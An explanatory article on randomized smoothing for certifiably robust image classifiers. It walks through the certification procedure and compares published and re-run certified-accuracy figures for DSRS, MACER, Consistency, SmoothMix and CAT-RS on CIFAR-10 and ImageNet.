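# Reproducing certified-accuracy results for randomized smoothing

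## How randomized smoothing produces a certified accuracy

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary image classifier into one whose answers provably stay the same when somebody alters the image slightly. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Researchers rank smoothing methods by certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a proof that no change below a stated size could alter the label. The measurement has about a dozen settings, and teams that repeat it often get a different number. Some of the gaps are large, but many are one or two percentage points, and some repeats give a higher number than the original. Published methods often differ by only a few points, so it matters what causes the gaps and which rankings hold despite them.

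Randomized smoothing addresses the problem that a classifier can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on images altered by an attacker. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a correctly labeled image that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier return a wrong class. For smoothing, the size of a perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 1 could change one value by its full range or a hundred values by a tenth of the range each. The ℓ2 ball of radius r around an image x contains all images within distance r of x, and a classifier is robust within that ball if it gives every image in it the same label.

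Most early defences were heuristic, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives this history as the reason for wanting proofs. Earlier methods proved robustness by analysing the inside of a network, but they did not scale to networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so the proof holds for a network of any size.

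### The guarantee

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, an ordinary network that maps an image to a class. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an image x, the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise ε is Gaussian and independent in every pixel value. Its standard deviation σ, the smoothing noise, is the same for every image. Write p_A for the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. If p_A exceeds one half, g gives the same answer for every image closer to x than

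R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Ecosyste.ms' *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a mirror of the description that accompanies the authors' code, gives an example. Suppose the base classifier labels 98% of the noisy copies "panda" and the other 2% "gibbon". Since Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05, the smoothed classifier still returns "panda" under any perturbation smaller than 2.05σ.

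The proof works by finding the worst base classifier that is compatible with p_A. For a fixed perturbation δ, moving the image from x to x + δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, so some copies that fell in the "panda" region may now fall outside it. The base classifier that loses the most is one whose "panda" region covers the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the shifted density to the original density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst "panda" region is therefore a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, on the side away from the perturbation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, makes this step rigorous.

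For a half-space the rest is a calculation in one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the original cloud, and the shift uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them. The probability of "panda" after the shift is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base classifier with the same p_A keeps at least this much probability, so the radius holds for all of them.

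R is the largest radius we can certify without knowing more about f, because the half-space classifier is consistent with the observed p_A and its prediction changes just beyond R.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the certified radius grew. Lecuyer and colleagues derived a radius from differential privacy, a theory of protecting personal records with noise. Li and colleagues derived a larger one from a measure of distance between distributions, and Cohen and colleagues then found the largest possible one. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues derived the same radius as Cohen and colleagues from a limit on how fast the smoothed classifier's probabilities can change.

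For any particular network, the certified radius is still only a lower bound on the radius within which the prediction stays the same. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class for every input, yet the formula certifies an arbitrarily small radius. A small certified radius can therefore mean that the prediction is fragile, or only that p_A gives little information about its robustness.

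### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so published radii are based on sampling. Cohen and colleagues named their sampling procedure CERTIFY, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) still describes it as the most widely used in the literature. For one image, it works as follows.

1. Draw n0 noisy copies of the image, classify them with the base classifier, and take the most frequent class as the guess.
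2. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count how many of them, k, the base classifier assigns to the guessed class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The defaults are n0 = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because a class can win the count in step 1 partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then overstate its probability. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. A class that is not the true favourite has a probability of at most one half, so the bound will almost always be too low to certify the guess, and CERTIFY will abstain. Few copies suffice for the guess because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, base classifiers tend to put most of their weight on one class.

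Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Each noisy copy independently receives the guessed class with probability p_A, so k follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the value of p at which a count of k or higher has probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make such a count less likely. Because the calculation uses the exact binomial distribution, not a normal approximation, the error rate is at most α even when k is very close to n, which gives the largest radii.

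Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of an image's 100,000 noisy copies receive the guessed class. The observed share is 0.99, and the lower bound on p_A is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by about 0.01. Even when all the copies receive the guessed class, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at this noise level.

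CERTIFY also gives up some radius for simplicity. The general form of the theorem uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class as well:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

CERTIFY uses 1 − p_A in place of an estimate of p_B, as if all the remaining copies went to a single other class, which simplifies the radius formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues found that base classifiers usually behave close to this way. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the version with both probabilities never gives a smaller radius and can certify an image even when p_A is below one half. The difference matters most at high noise, where the base classifier spreads its answers over more classes. Two teams can therefore report different radii for the same network if they use different forms of the theorem.

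Sampling on this scale is slow. On a 2019 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each image of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. At that speed, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take about 42 hours per network, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take about 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified all of CIFAR-10 but only every hundredth ImageNet image, 500 in total. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) still name the tens of thousands of network evaluations per image as a main obstacle to using the method. The slowness gives every team a reason to draw fewer copies or certify fewer images.

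### From single radii to a percentage

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. Wrong answers and abstentions count as failures at every r. The image with a radius of 0.57 is a success at r = 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and a failure at 0.75. At r = 0, certified accuracy is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier without any attack.

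The base classifier must label noisy copies of an image much more consistently to certify a larger radius r. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.25 requires a lower bound on p_A of 0.841, a radius of 0.5 requires 0.977, and a radius of 0.75 requires 0.9987. A small change in consistency can therefore determine whether an image counts toward certified accuracy at the larger radii.

The reported figure is an approximate certified accuracy because each certificate has a probability of up to α of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derive a formula that turns the measured accuracy into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy, but they call the difference negligible and leave it out of their tables. If the bound has a 0.001 probability of being wrong, the formula subtracts about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 test images. For 500 images it subtracts about one point, which is not small compared with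 the differences between some methods.

Many papers also report the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set with wrong and abstained predictions counted as zero. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) adopted it in *MACER* because one model often has higher certified accuracy at small radii and another at large ones, which leaves no single best model. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. Sun and colleagues object that gains on easy images raise it far more than gains on hard ones.

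All these figures depend on a base classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and a network trained only on clean images usually is not. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the network to label images correctly after adding Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ that they later use for certification.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019) reports CIFAR-10 results that later papers use as a baseline. The results came from a 110-layer residual network, a common design for image classifiers, trained separately at each noise level. Each table entry is the certified accuracy, in per cent, over the full test set at the radius r given in the column heading.

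| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

In the row for σ = 0.25, certified accuracy drops from 25% to zero at a radius of 1.0 because that radius exceeds the maximum that can be certified at that noise level. More noise allows larger radii to be certified but lowers accuracy at small ones.

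Papers often quote only the best entry in each column. For example, Salman and colleagues give the 2019 baseline as 61, 43, 32 and 22% at r = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, but no single network in the table achieves all four. Someone who certified only the σ = 0.25 network would fall seven points short of the quoted figure at r = 0.75, even though both measurements were correct.

### What a second team repeats

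Reproductions differ in how much of the original work they repeat. Re-certification means rerunning only the certification, using the network weights that the authors released. Retraining means using the authors' code to train a new network and then certifying it. Re-implementation means writing new code from the description of the method. Cohen and colleagues provide separate programs for training and certification, and the trained weights are a separate download.

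When a model is re-certified with unchanged settings, only the random noise draws differ. Retraining also changes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. With re-implementation, the code can also differ wherever the paper omitted a detail or the second team understood one differently. A two-point gap is therefore more surprising after re-certification than after retraining, and needs a different explanation.

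In an early case, Zhai and colleagues used as a baseline the CIFAR-10 models that Cohen and colleagues had released, along with the released certification code. At σ = 0.25 they report 75, 60, 43 and 26% at r = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where the original table has 77, 61, 42 and 25%. The two-point drop at r = 0 more plausibly comes from a different selection of test images than from fresh noise. The code's sample command certifies every twentieth CIFAR-10 image, 500 in total, whereas the original table covers all 10,000. Fresh noise is an unlikely cause because, with 100,000 copies, only images whose p_A is very close to one half can switch between success and failure at r = 0.

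The original authors' figures differ slightly between two places. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the paper gives 37% at r = 1.0 and 29% at r = 1.5, while the description that Ecosyste.ms mirrors gives 38% and 28%. Each difference is one percentage point, or five images in a test set of 500.

To reproduce the CIFAR-10 table, a team has to match several choices, including m, the number of noisy copies of each training image used in one training step.

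| Choice | Setting behind the 2019 CIFAR-10 table |
|---|---|
| Base classifier | 110-layer residual network |
| Training noise | Equal to the smoothing noise |
| Noise copies per image (m) | 1 |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy |
| Other changes to training images | Random horizontal flips and crops |
| Smoothing noise (σ) | 0.12, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 |
| n0, n and α | 100, 100,000 and 0.001 |
| Lower bound on p_A | One-sided Clopper–Pearson |
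| Form of the radius | σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with p_B set to 1 − p_A |
| Test images | All 10,000 |
| Pixel units | 0 to 1, with noise added before the colour channels are standardised |

Some of these choices affect certified accuracy more than others. Salman and colleagues changed the training but kept CERTIFY, the value of α and the network architecture. They computed adversarial perturbations against the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the perturbed images. The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%, far more than the one or two points between Zhai and colleagues' baseline and the original. Part of that rise may come from selection, because the 58% is the best result from a much larger pool than the four networks behind the 43%. The new training method adds settings such as the perturbation size and the number of attack steps,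 and according to Zhai and colleagues, Salman and colleagues released hundreds of models.

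## Reported and re-run numbers side by side

Two kinds of work show how much certified accuracy changes when researchers measure it again. In a formal reproduction, a team tries to repeat the tables of a published paper. Researchers who propose a new training method also often recertify or retrain older models for comparison.

### A formal reproduction of DSRS

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the main experiments on Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS), a 2022 method. DSRS keeps the smoothed classifier but calculates the radius differently. The standard certificate uses only p_A, while DSRS also measures how often the base classifier returns the top class under a second, narrower noise distribution (for example, one with a standard deviation of 0.4 when σ = 0.5). The second measurement rules out many base classifiers that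 fit the first, and the worst one that remains usually allows a larger radius. With exact probabilities, the DSRS radius is never smaller than the standard one.

DSRS's gain over the standard certificate depends on the shape of the noise. The main experiments use generalised Gaussian noise, which has an extra parameter k. Gupta and colleagues found that DSRS gives a larger ACR than the standard certificate only when k is within about 15 of half the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, half is 1,536, and the experiments use k = 1,530. With ordinary Gaussian noise, DSRS does no better than the standard certificate and sometimes slightly worse.

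Gupta and colleagues used the DSRS authors' code to retrain the networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with three noise levels and three training methods. They ran the main experiments three times and reported 95% intervals. Conditions for a close match were unusually good because the DSRS authors answered questions, suggested further experiments and commented on the write-up. Computing time was the main obstacle. Certifying a CIFAR-10 network took more than 25 hours on one graphics card, and in some cases more than 65, and the team left out ImageNet.

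They summarize the CIFAR-10 results by saying that the re-run came within 1.7% of the reported values and was higher about half the time. The underlying table is somewhat less favourable. It has 63 pairs of reported and re-run DSRS accuracies, broken down below by training method. Gaps are in percentage points and are negative where the re-run was lower.

| Training method | Pairs | Re-run higher | Re-run lower | Equal | Mean size of gap | Largest gap |
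|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.1 |
| Consistency | 21 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.4 |
| SmoothMix | 21 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 0.8 | −4.2 |

The re-run is higher in 24 of the 63 pairs (38%). Three pairs differ by more than 1.7 points. The largest gap is for SmoothMix at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, where the DSRS paper reports 64.7% and the re-run gave 60.5 ± 0.6%. At r = 0.5, the same networks reached 53.2%, against a reported 55.5%. The third is Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, where the re-run gave 40.6%, against a reported 42.7%. No MNIST pair differs by more than 1.5 points.

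The 60.5% is also lower than the 63.9% that the DSRS authors reported for SmoothMix with the standard certificate. DSRS should do at least as well as the standard certificate on the same network, so the retrained networks were probably less accurate at small radii. At r = 0.75 they reached 42.5%, above the reported 41.1%. Training that puts more weight on robustness lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at larger ones, so a training setting may have differed, but Gupta and colleagues do not identify a cause.

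In 27 of the 63 pairs, the reported value lies outside the re-run's 95% interval. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because the interval is for the average of three runs, while the reported value appears to come from a single run. Even a fourth run of identical code would fall outside such an interval about 16% to 43% of the time, depending on the formula the team used to calculate it.

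#### Whether DSRS still beats the standard certificate

In the main tables, Gupta and colleagues set their re-run DSRS results beside standard-certificate results taken from the original paper. The two sets of figures come from different networks, so comparing them can mislead. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the re-run DSRS figure is 52.8% and the reported standard figure is 53.7%, which makes DSRS look worse. In a later table, Gupta and colleagues certify their own networks both ways at σ = 0.5, and the standard certificate gives 50.7%, 2.1 points below DSRS.

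The same table gives the ACR for both certificates, along with results for ordinary Gaussian noise at the same σ.

| Training method | Standard, generalised noise | DSRS, generalised noise | Standard, ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 |
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 |

With generalised noise, the ACR advantage of DSRS nearly disappears for Consistency and SmoothMix. But with Consistency, DSRS has higher certified accuracy than the standard certificate at every listed radius, by 2.2 to 2.9 points from r = 1.0 to 1.5. The area under the accuracy curve from r = 0.25 to 1.5 alone should give DSRS an ACR lead of about 0.02. Either the standard certificate offsets that lead at other radii, most plausibly beyond r = 1.5, or one of the figures is wrong.

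The last column matters more for choosing a method. In these re-runs, the standard certificate with ordinary Gaussian noise has a higher ACR than DSRS with the noise that suits it best. The reproduction therefore supports the narrow claim that DSRS certifies more images at medium and large radii when the noise is generalised Gaussian, but it does not show that switching from ordinary smoothing to DSRS improves the ACR.

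Gupta and colleagues also tried starting from networks already trained on adversarial images. With Gaussian training, starting from one of these networks raised the DSRS figure from 0.467 to 0.547, more than twice the gain from replacing the standard certificate with DSRS.

### Four training methods in successive papers

Baseline tables provide repeats of four well-known training methods:

- MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger certified radius.
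- Consistency comes from Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. It penalises a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image. A weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty.
- SmoothMix comes from Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*. It searches near each image for inputs that the smoothed classifier confidently assigns to another class, and trains the network to be less certain on the way there.
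- CAT-RS comes from Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. It looks for the hardest noise only around images that the network already labels reliably. For the others, it leaves out some of the hardest noisy copies.

The next table lists the ACR of each method on CIFAR-10. The figures in the middle column come from baseline tables by Jeong, Shin and their co-authors, and those in the last column come from Sun and colleagues. Every model is a 110-layer residual network, and all the certificates use n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

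| Method | σ | Original paper | Later baseline | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.529 |
| MACER | 0.50 | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| MACER | 1.00 | 0.792 | 0.744 | 0.760 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 0.551 | 0.552 | 0.547 |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 0.725 (λ = 10), 0.737 (λ = 20) | 0.720 | 0.716 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.727 (λ = 10), 0.742 (λ = 20) | 0.756 | 0.757 |
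| SmoothMix | 0.25 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.543 |
| SmoothMix | 0.50 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.738 |
| SmoothMix | 1.00 | – | 0.773 | 0.788 |
| CAT-RS | 0.25 | 0.562 | – | 0.562 |
| CAT-RS | 0.50 | 0.757 | – | 0.757 |
| CAT-RS | 1.00 | 0.815 | – | 0.815 |

At σ = 1.0, the starting figure for SmoothMix is the baseline in the CAT-RS paper, which shares two authors with *SmoothMix*. At σ = 0.5, the SmoothMix figures are for the version that also trains on a one-step adversarial image. The original ACR without that step is 0.715.

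The table below gives the certified accuracies behind these averages, in per cent. Each cell lists the original figure, the later baseline and Sun and colleagues' figure, in that order. The large radius is 0.75 for σ = 0.25, 1.5 for σ = 0.5 and 2.0 for σ = 1.0. The original Consistency figures at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 are for λ = 10.

| Method | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | Large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
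| MACER | 0.25 | 81 / 79.5 / 78.7 | 59 / 55.8 / 55.9 | 43 / 40.6 / 40.8 |
| MACER | 0.50 | 66 / 64.2 / 64.7 | 53 / 49.9 / 49.5 | 19 / 20.2 / 19.2 |
| MACER | 1.00 | 45 / 41.4 / 39.5 | 38 / 35.2 / 34.6 | 18 / 17.4 / 18.6 |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 75.9 / 75.8 / 75.8 | 57.6 / 58.1 / 57.5 | 46.9 / 46.7 / 46.0 |
| Consistency | 0.50 | 64.8 / 64.3 / 64.1 | 50.9 / 50.6 / 50.3 | 22.8 / 22.8 / 22.6 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 47.1 / 46.3 / 45.7 | 38.1 / 38.1 / 37.8 | 15.6 / 16.6 / 16.6 |
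| SmoothMix | 0.25 | 77.1 / 77.1 / 77.1 | 57.9 / 57.9 / 56.8 | 46.7 / 46.7 / 45.0 |
| SmoothMix | 0.50 | 61.8 / 61.8 / 60.6 | 49.5 / 49.5 / 49.3 | 25.7 / 25.7 / 26.4 |
| SmoothMix | 1.00 | – / 45.1 / 42.4 | – / 37.5 / 36.7 | – / 17.2 / 18.6 |
| CAT-RS | 0.25 | 76.3 / – / 76.3 | 58.8 / – / 58.8 | 48.2 / – / 48.2 |
| CAT-RS | 0.50 | 62.3 / – / 62.3 | 50.5 / – / 50.5 | 27.1 / – / 27.1 |
| CAT-RS | 1.00 | 43.2 / – / 43.2 | 37.2 / – / 37.2 | 19.3 / – / 19.3 |

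The repeats differ in kind, and only one gap has a confirmed cause. Each line below applies to all the noise levels compared.

| Repeat | What the team repeated | Test images | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACER, by Jeong and Shin | Re-certification of released weights | 10,000, against 500 originally | Confirmed: choice of test images |
| MACER, by Sun and colleagues | Probably retraining | Probably 10,000 | Unknown |
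| Consistency, in the SmoothMix and CAT-RS papers | Unclear; both original authors took part | 10,000 | Unknown, possibly a revised loss |
| Consistency, by Sun and colleagues | Probably retraining | Probably 10,000 | Unknown |
| SmoothMix, in the CAT-RS paper | Figures identical to the original | 10,000 | No gap |
| SmoothMix, by Sun and colleagues | Probably retraining | Probably 10,000 | Unknown |
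| CAT-RS, by Sun and colleagues | Probably no new measurement | Probably 10,000 | No gap |

The word "probably" is there because Sun and colleagues used released models where they could and retrained the rest, but did not say which rows came from which. Their row for SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, matches the row in the CAT-RS paper at every radius, so both papers presumably used the same released weights. Their MACER row differs from the re-certified one. At σ = 1.0 and r = 0, they report 39.5%, while the released weights gave 41.4%. That difference is 190 of 10,000 images, far more than new noise samples could change.

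#### MACER and the 500 images

MACER's results drop more between the original paper and the later baselines than any others in the table. Jeong and Shin certified the released weights and found lower accuracy than the original paper in 20 of the 22 entries the two papers share, by up to 3.7 points. They traced the difference to the test images, because the MACER code certified 500 consecutive images by default and they certified all 10,000. Both evaluations used the same network, so the gap doesn't show whether MACER's training is repeatable.

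The correction reversed the paper's main comparison. Zhai and colleagues reported a higher ACR for MACER than for the best SmoothAdv model at all three noise levels. On the full test set, Jeong and Shin found that the SmoothAdv model had the higher ACR at each level.

| σ | MACER / SmoothAdv, Zhai and colleagues | MACER / SmoothAdv, Jeong and Shin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 / 0.538 | 0.531 / 0.544 |
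| 0.50 | 0.726 / 0.709 | 0.691 / 0.717 |
| 1.00 | 0.792 / 0.787 | 0.744 / 0.785 |

SmoothAdv's figures barely change between the two papers, whereas MACER's fall by 0.025 to 0.048. If Zhai and colleagues had certified both methods on the same 500 images, an unusually easy selection should have raised both methods' figures. One possible explanation is that they certified SmoothAdv on every twentieth image, as in the 2019 sample command, and MACER on 500 consecutive images.

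A matching ACR can also point to the wrong cause. When Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for 150 passes over the data instead of 440, they obtained an ACR of 0.531 at σ = 0.25, the same figure Jeong and Shin later obtained from the released weights. But the shorter training gave certified accuracies of 76% at r = 0 and 57% at r = 0.5, while the released weights gave 79.5% and 55.8%. At σ = 0.5 the ACRs also differ, at 0.712 for the shorter training and 0.691 for the released weights.

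The re-certified MACER figures appear again, identical to the last digit, in the SmoothMix and CAT-RS papers. Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin co-wrote all three papers, and the matching digits suggest a single measurement rather than three independent confirmations.

Jeong and Shin trained MACER on MNIST themselves and got a higher ACR than the original paper reported, with 0.920 instead of 0.918 at σ = 0.25, 1.594 instead of 1.583 at σ = 0.5, and 1.570 instead of 1.520 at σ = 1.0. The largest improvement, at σ = 1.0, came with a changed setting. Training failed there with the published weight of 16 on the robustness term, so they had to lower it to 6.

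#### Consistency and its two settings

The Consistency figures differ little at σ = 0.25. At the higher noise levels, the gap depends on which original row is used for comparison. At σ = 0.5, the 2020 paper reports an ACR of 0.725 for λ = 10 and 0.737 for λ = 20. The stronger penalty, λ = 20, lowers accuracy by 5.8 points at r = 0 and raises it by 4.9 points at r = 1.75. The later baseline of 0.720 is closer to the λ = 10 result.

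The choice affects how large SmoothMix's advantage looks. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong and colleagues present the rise from 0.720 to 0.737 at σ = 0.5 as a significant improvement over the previous best result, but the 2020 Consistency paper had already reported 0.737 for λ = 20. SmoothMix is still more accurate at r = 0 (61.8% against 59.0%), so the two models balance accuracy and robustness differently despite equal averages.

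At σ = 1.0, the later baseline of 0.756 is higher than either original figure. Jeong and colleagues state in the CAT-RS paper that they used the configuration with the best reported ACR at each noise level. That fits the rise at σ = 1.0 but not the 0.720 at σ = 0.5. A revision of the Consistency loss after the 2020 version would explain both, though neither later paper describes one in its main text. Sun and colleagues came within 0.005 of the later baseline at all three noise levels, which makes Consistency the most repeatable of the retrained methods.

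On ImageNet, the Consistency figures also rose at one noise level and fell at the other. Jeong and Shin reported 0.809 at σ = 0.5 and 1.008 at σ = 1.0. Sun and colleagues list 0.822 and 0.982, and the CAT-RS paper also lists 0.982 at σ = 1.0.

#### SmoothMix and CAT-RS

Whether Sun and colleagues' re-run of SmoothMix did better or worse than the original depends on the radius, which a single average like the ACR can hide. At σ = 0.5, their accuracy is 1.2 points lower at r = 0 and 0.7 points higher at r = 1.5. These changes nearly cancel out, leaving the ACR only 0.001 above the original. The differences are larger at σ = 1.0, where accuracy falls from 45.1% to 42.4% at r = 0 and rises from 17.2% to 18.6% at r = 2.0, while the ACR goes up by 0.015.

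At σ = 0.25, the re-run figures are lower at every radius except r = 0, where both are 77.1%. The ACR falls by 0.010, which is large compared with the seed-to-seed standard deviation of about 0.002 that Sun and colleagues measured for their own method at this noise level. SmoothMix led Consistency by 0.001 in the original comparison but trails it by 0.004 in the re-run. It still leads at the two higher noise levels.

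The DSRS reproduction also provides a looser check at σ = 0.5. With ordinary Gaussian noise and the standard certificate, Gupta and colleagues obtained an ACR of 0.681 for Consistency and 0.713 for SmoothMix, which are 0.039 and 0.024 below the baselines in the CAT-RS paper. They worked from the DSRS code and did not try to match the original training papers' settings, so different settings could account for the whole gap.

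The CAT-RS rows match the original too closely to count as a repeat. All 23 non-zero accuracies and all three ACRs in Sun and colleagues' table are identical to those in the original paper. Even with the same weights, fresh noise would probably have changed at least one accuracy by a tenth of a point. Sun and colleagues most likely took the figures from the paper or from saved certification results. CAT-RS has the highest ACR of the four methods at every noise level, but that lead still depends on the original paper's measurements of CAT-RS.

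### The typical gap

The CAT-RS paper and the table of Sun and colleagues both report CIFAR-10 accuracies for MACER, Consistency and SmoothMix, which gives 69 pairs of non-zero values. Without the original MACER figures, which come from 500 images, these pairs show about the same spread as the DSRS reproduction.

| Comparison | Pairs | Later figure higher | Later figure lower | Equal | Mean size of gap | Gaps above 1 point | Largest gap |
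|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRS, original against re-run | 63 | 24 | 34 | 5 | 0.6 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Three training methods, CAT-RS paper against Sun and colleagues | 69 | 21 | 40 | 8 | 0.6 | 14 | −2.7 |

A typical gap is about half a point, and about one in five is larger than a point. Later figures are more often lower than higher, but a third are higher. In Sun and colleagues' table, the direction of the gap depends on the radius. At r = 0, six of the nine later figures are lower and one is higher. At σ = 1.0 and radii of 1.5 or more, 12 of the 15 are higher.

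The pairs are not independent, because each network contributes accuracies at several radii. The evidence also comes from very few teams. The DSRS study is the only formal reproduction here, and it covers one certification method and had the original authors' help. The other comparisons come from papers written mainly to promote something else, and much of the earlier baseline data comes from one research group.

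## Noise levels in training and certification

Repeats typically differ by about half a point, but changing the noise level can move certified accuracy by tens of points. In the CIFAR-10 table of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy at r = 0 drops from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1.00. A team reproducing a result has to match both the training noise and the smoothing noise, which most papers set equal and report as a single σ.

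### The trade-off in the smoothing noise

Raising the smoothing noise σ increases the multiplier in the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but it also lowers p_A, because the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisier copies. Doubling σ therefore enlarges the radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by less than half. For example, an image with p_A = 0.977 at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.5. At σ = 0.5, it needs a p_A above 0.841 to have a larger radius.

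For a linear classifier with two classes, the two effects cancel exactly. If an image lies at distance d from the boundary, p_A is Φ(d/σ), and the radius is σ × d/σ = d at every noise level. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the effects do not cancel. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, so a small σ cannot certify large radii.

In *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) measured how much abstentions and wrong answers each contribute to the loss of accuracy as σ rises. They ran the 2019 procedure on CIFAR-10 and reported the two as separate percentages.

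| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.25 | 74.8 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| 0.50 | 65.2 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| 1.00 | 47.2 | 29.0 | 23.8 |

Extra abstentions account for 25 of the 34 points lost between the first row and the last. The form of the theorem that also uses p_B could recover some of these abstentions, since it does not need p_A to exceed one half. The accuracies are within about two points of the original 83, 77, 66 and 47%. All twelve percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images.

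Noise also lowers accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Súkeník and colleagues cite a measurement by Mohapatra and colleagues in which accuracy on cats, the worst CIFAR-10 class, fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00. Accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.00.

Because of the trade-off, the best σ depends on the radius. The table below gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent. The zeros are at radii above the cap for that σ.

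| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best σ is 0.25 at r = 0.5, 0.50 at r = 1.0 and 1.00 at r = 3.0. The paper's headline certified accuracies use the best network at each radius and are 49, 37, 19 and 12% at r = 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The CIFAR-10 baseline that later papers quote also uses the best network at each radius. A team that re-ran only σ = 1.00 would match the headline figures at r = 2.0 and 3.0 but fall 11 and 4 percentage points short at r = 0.5 and 1.0.

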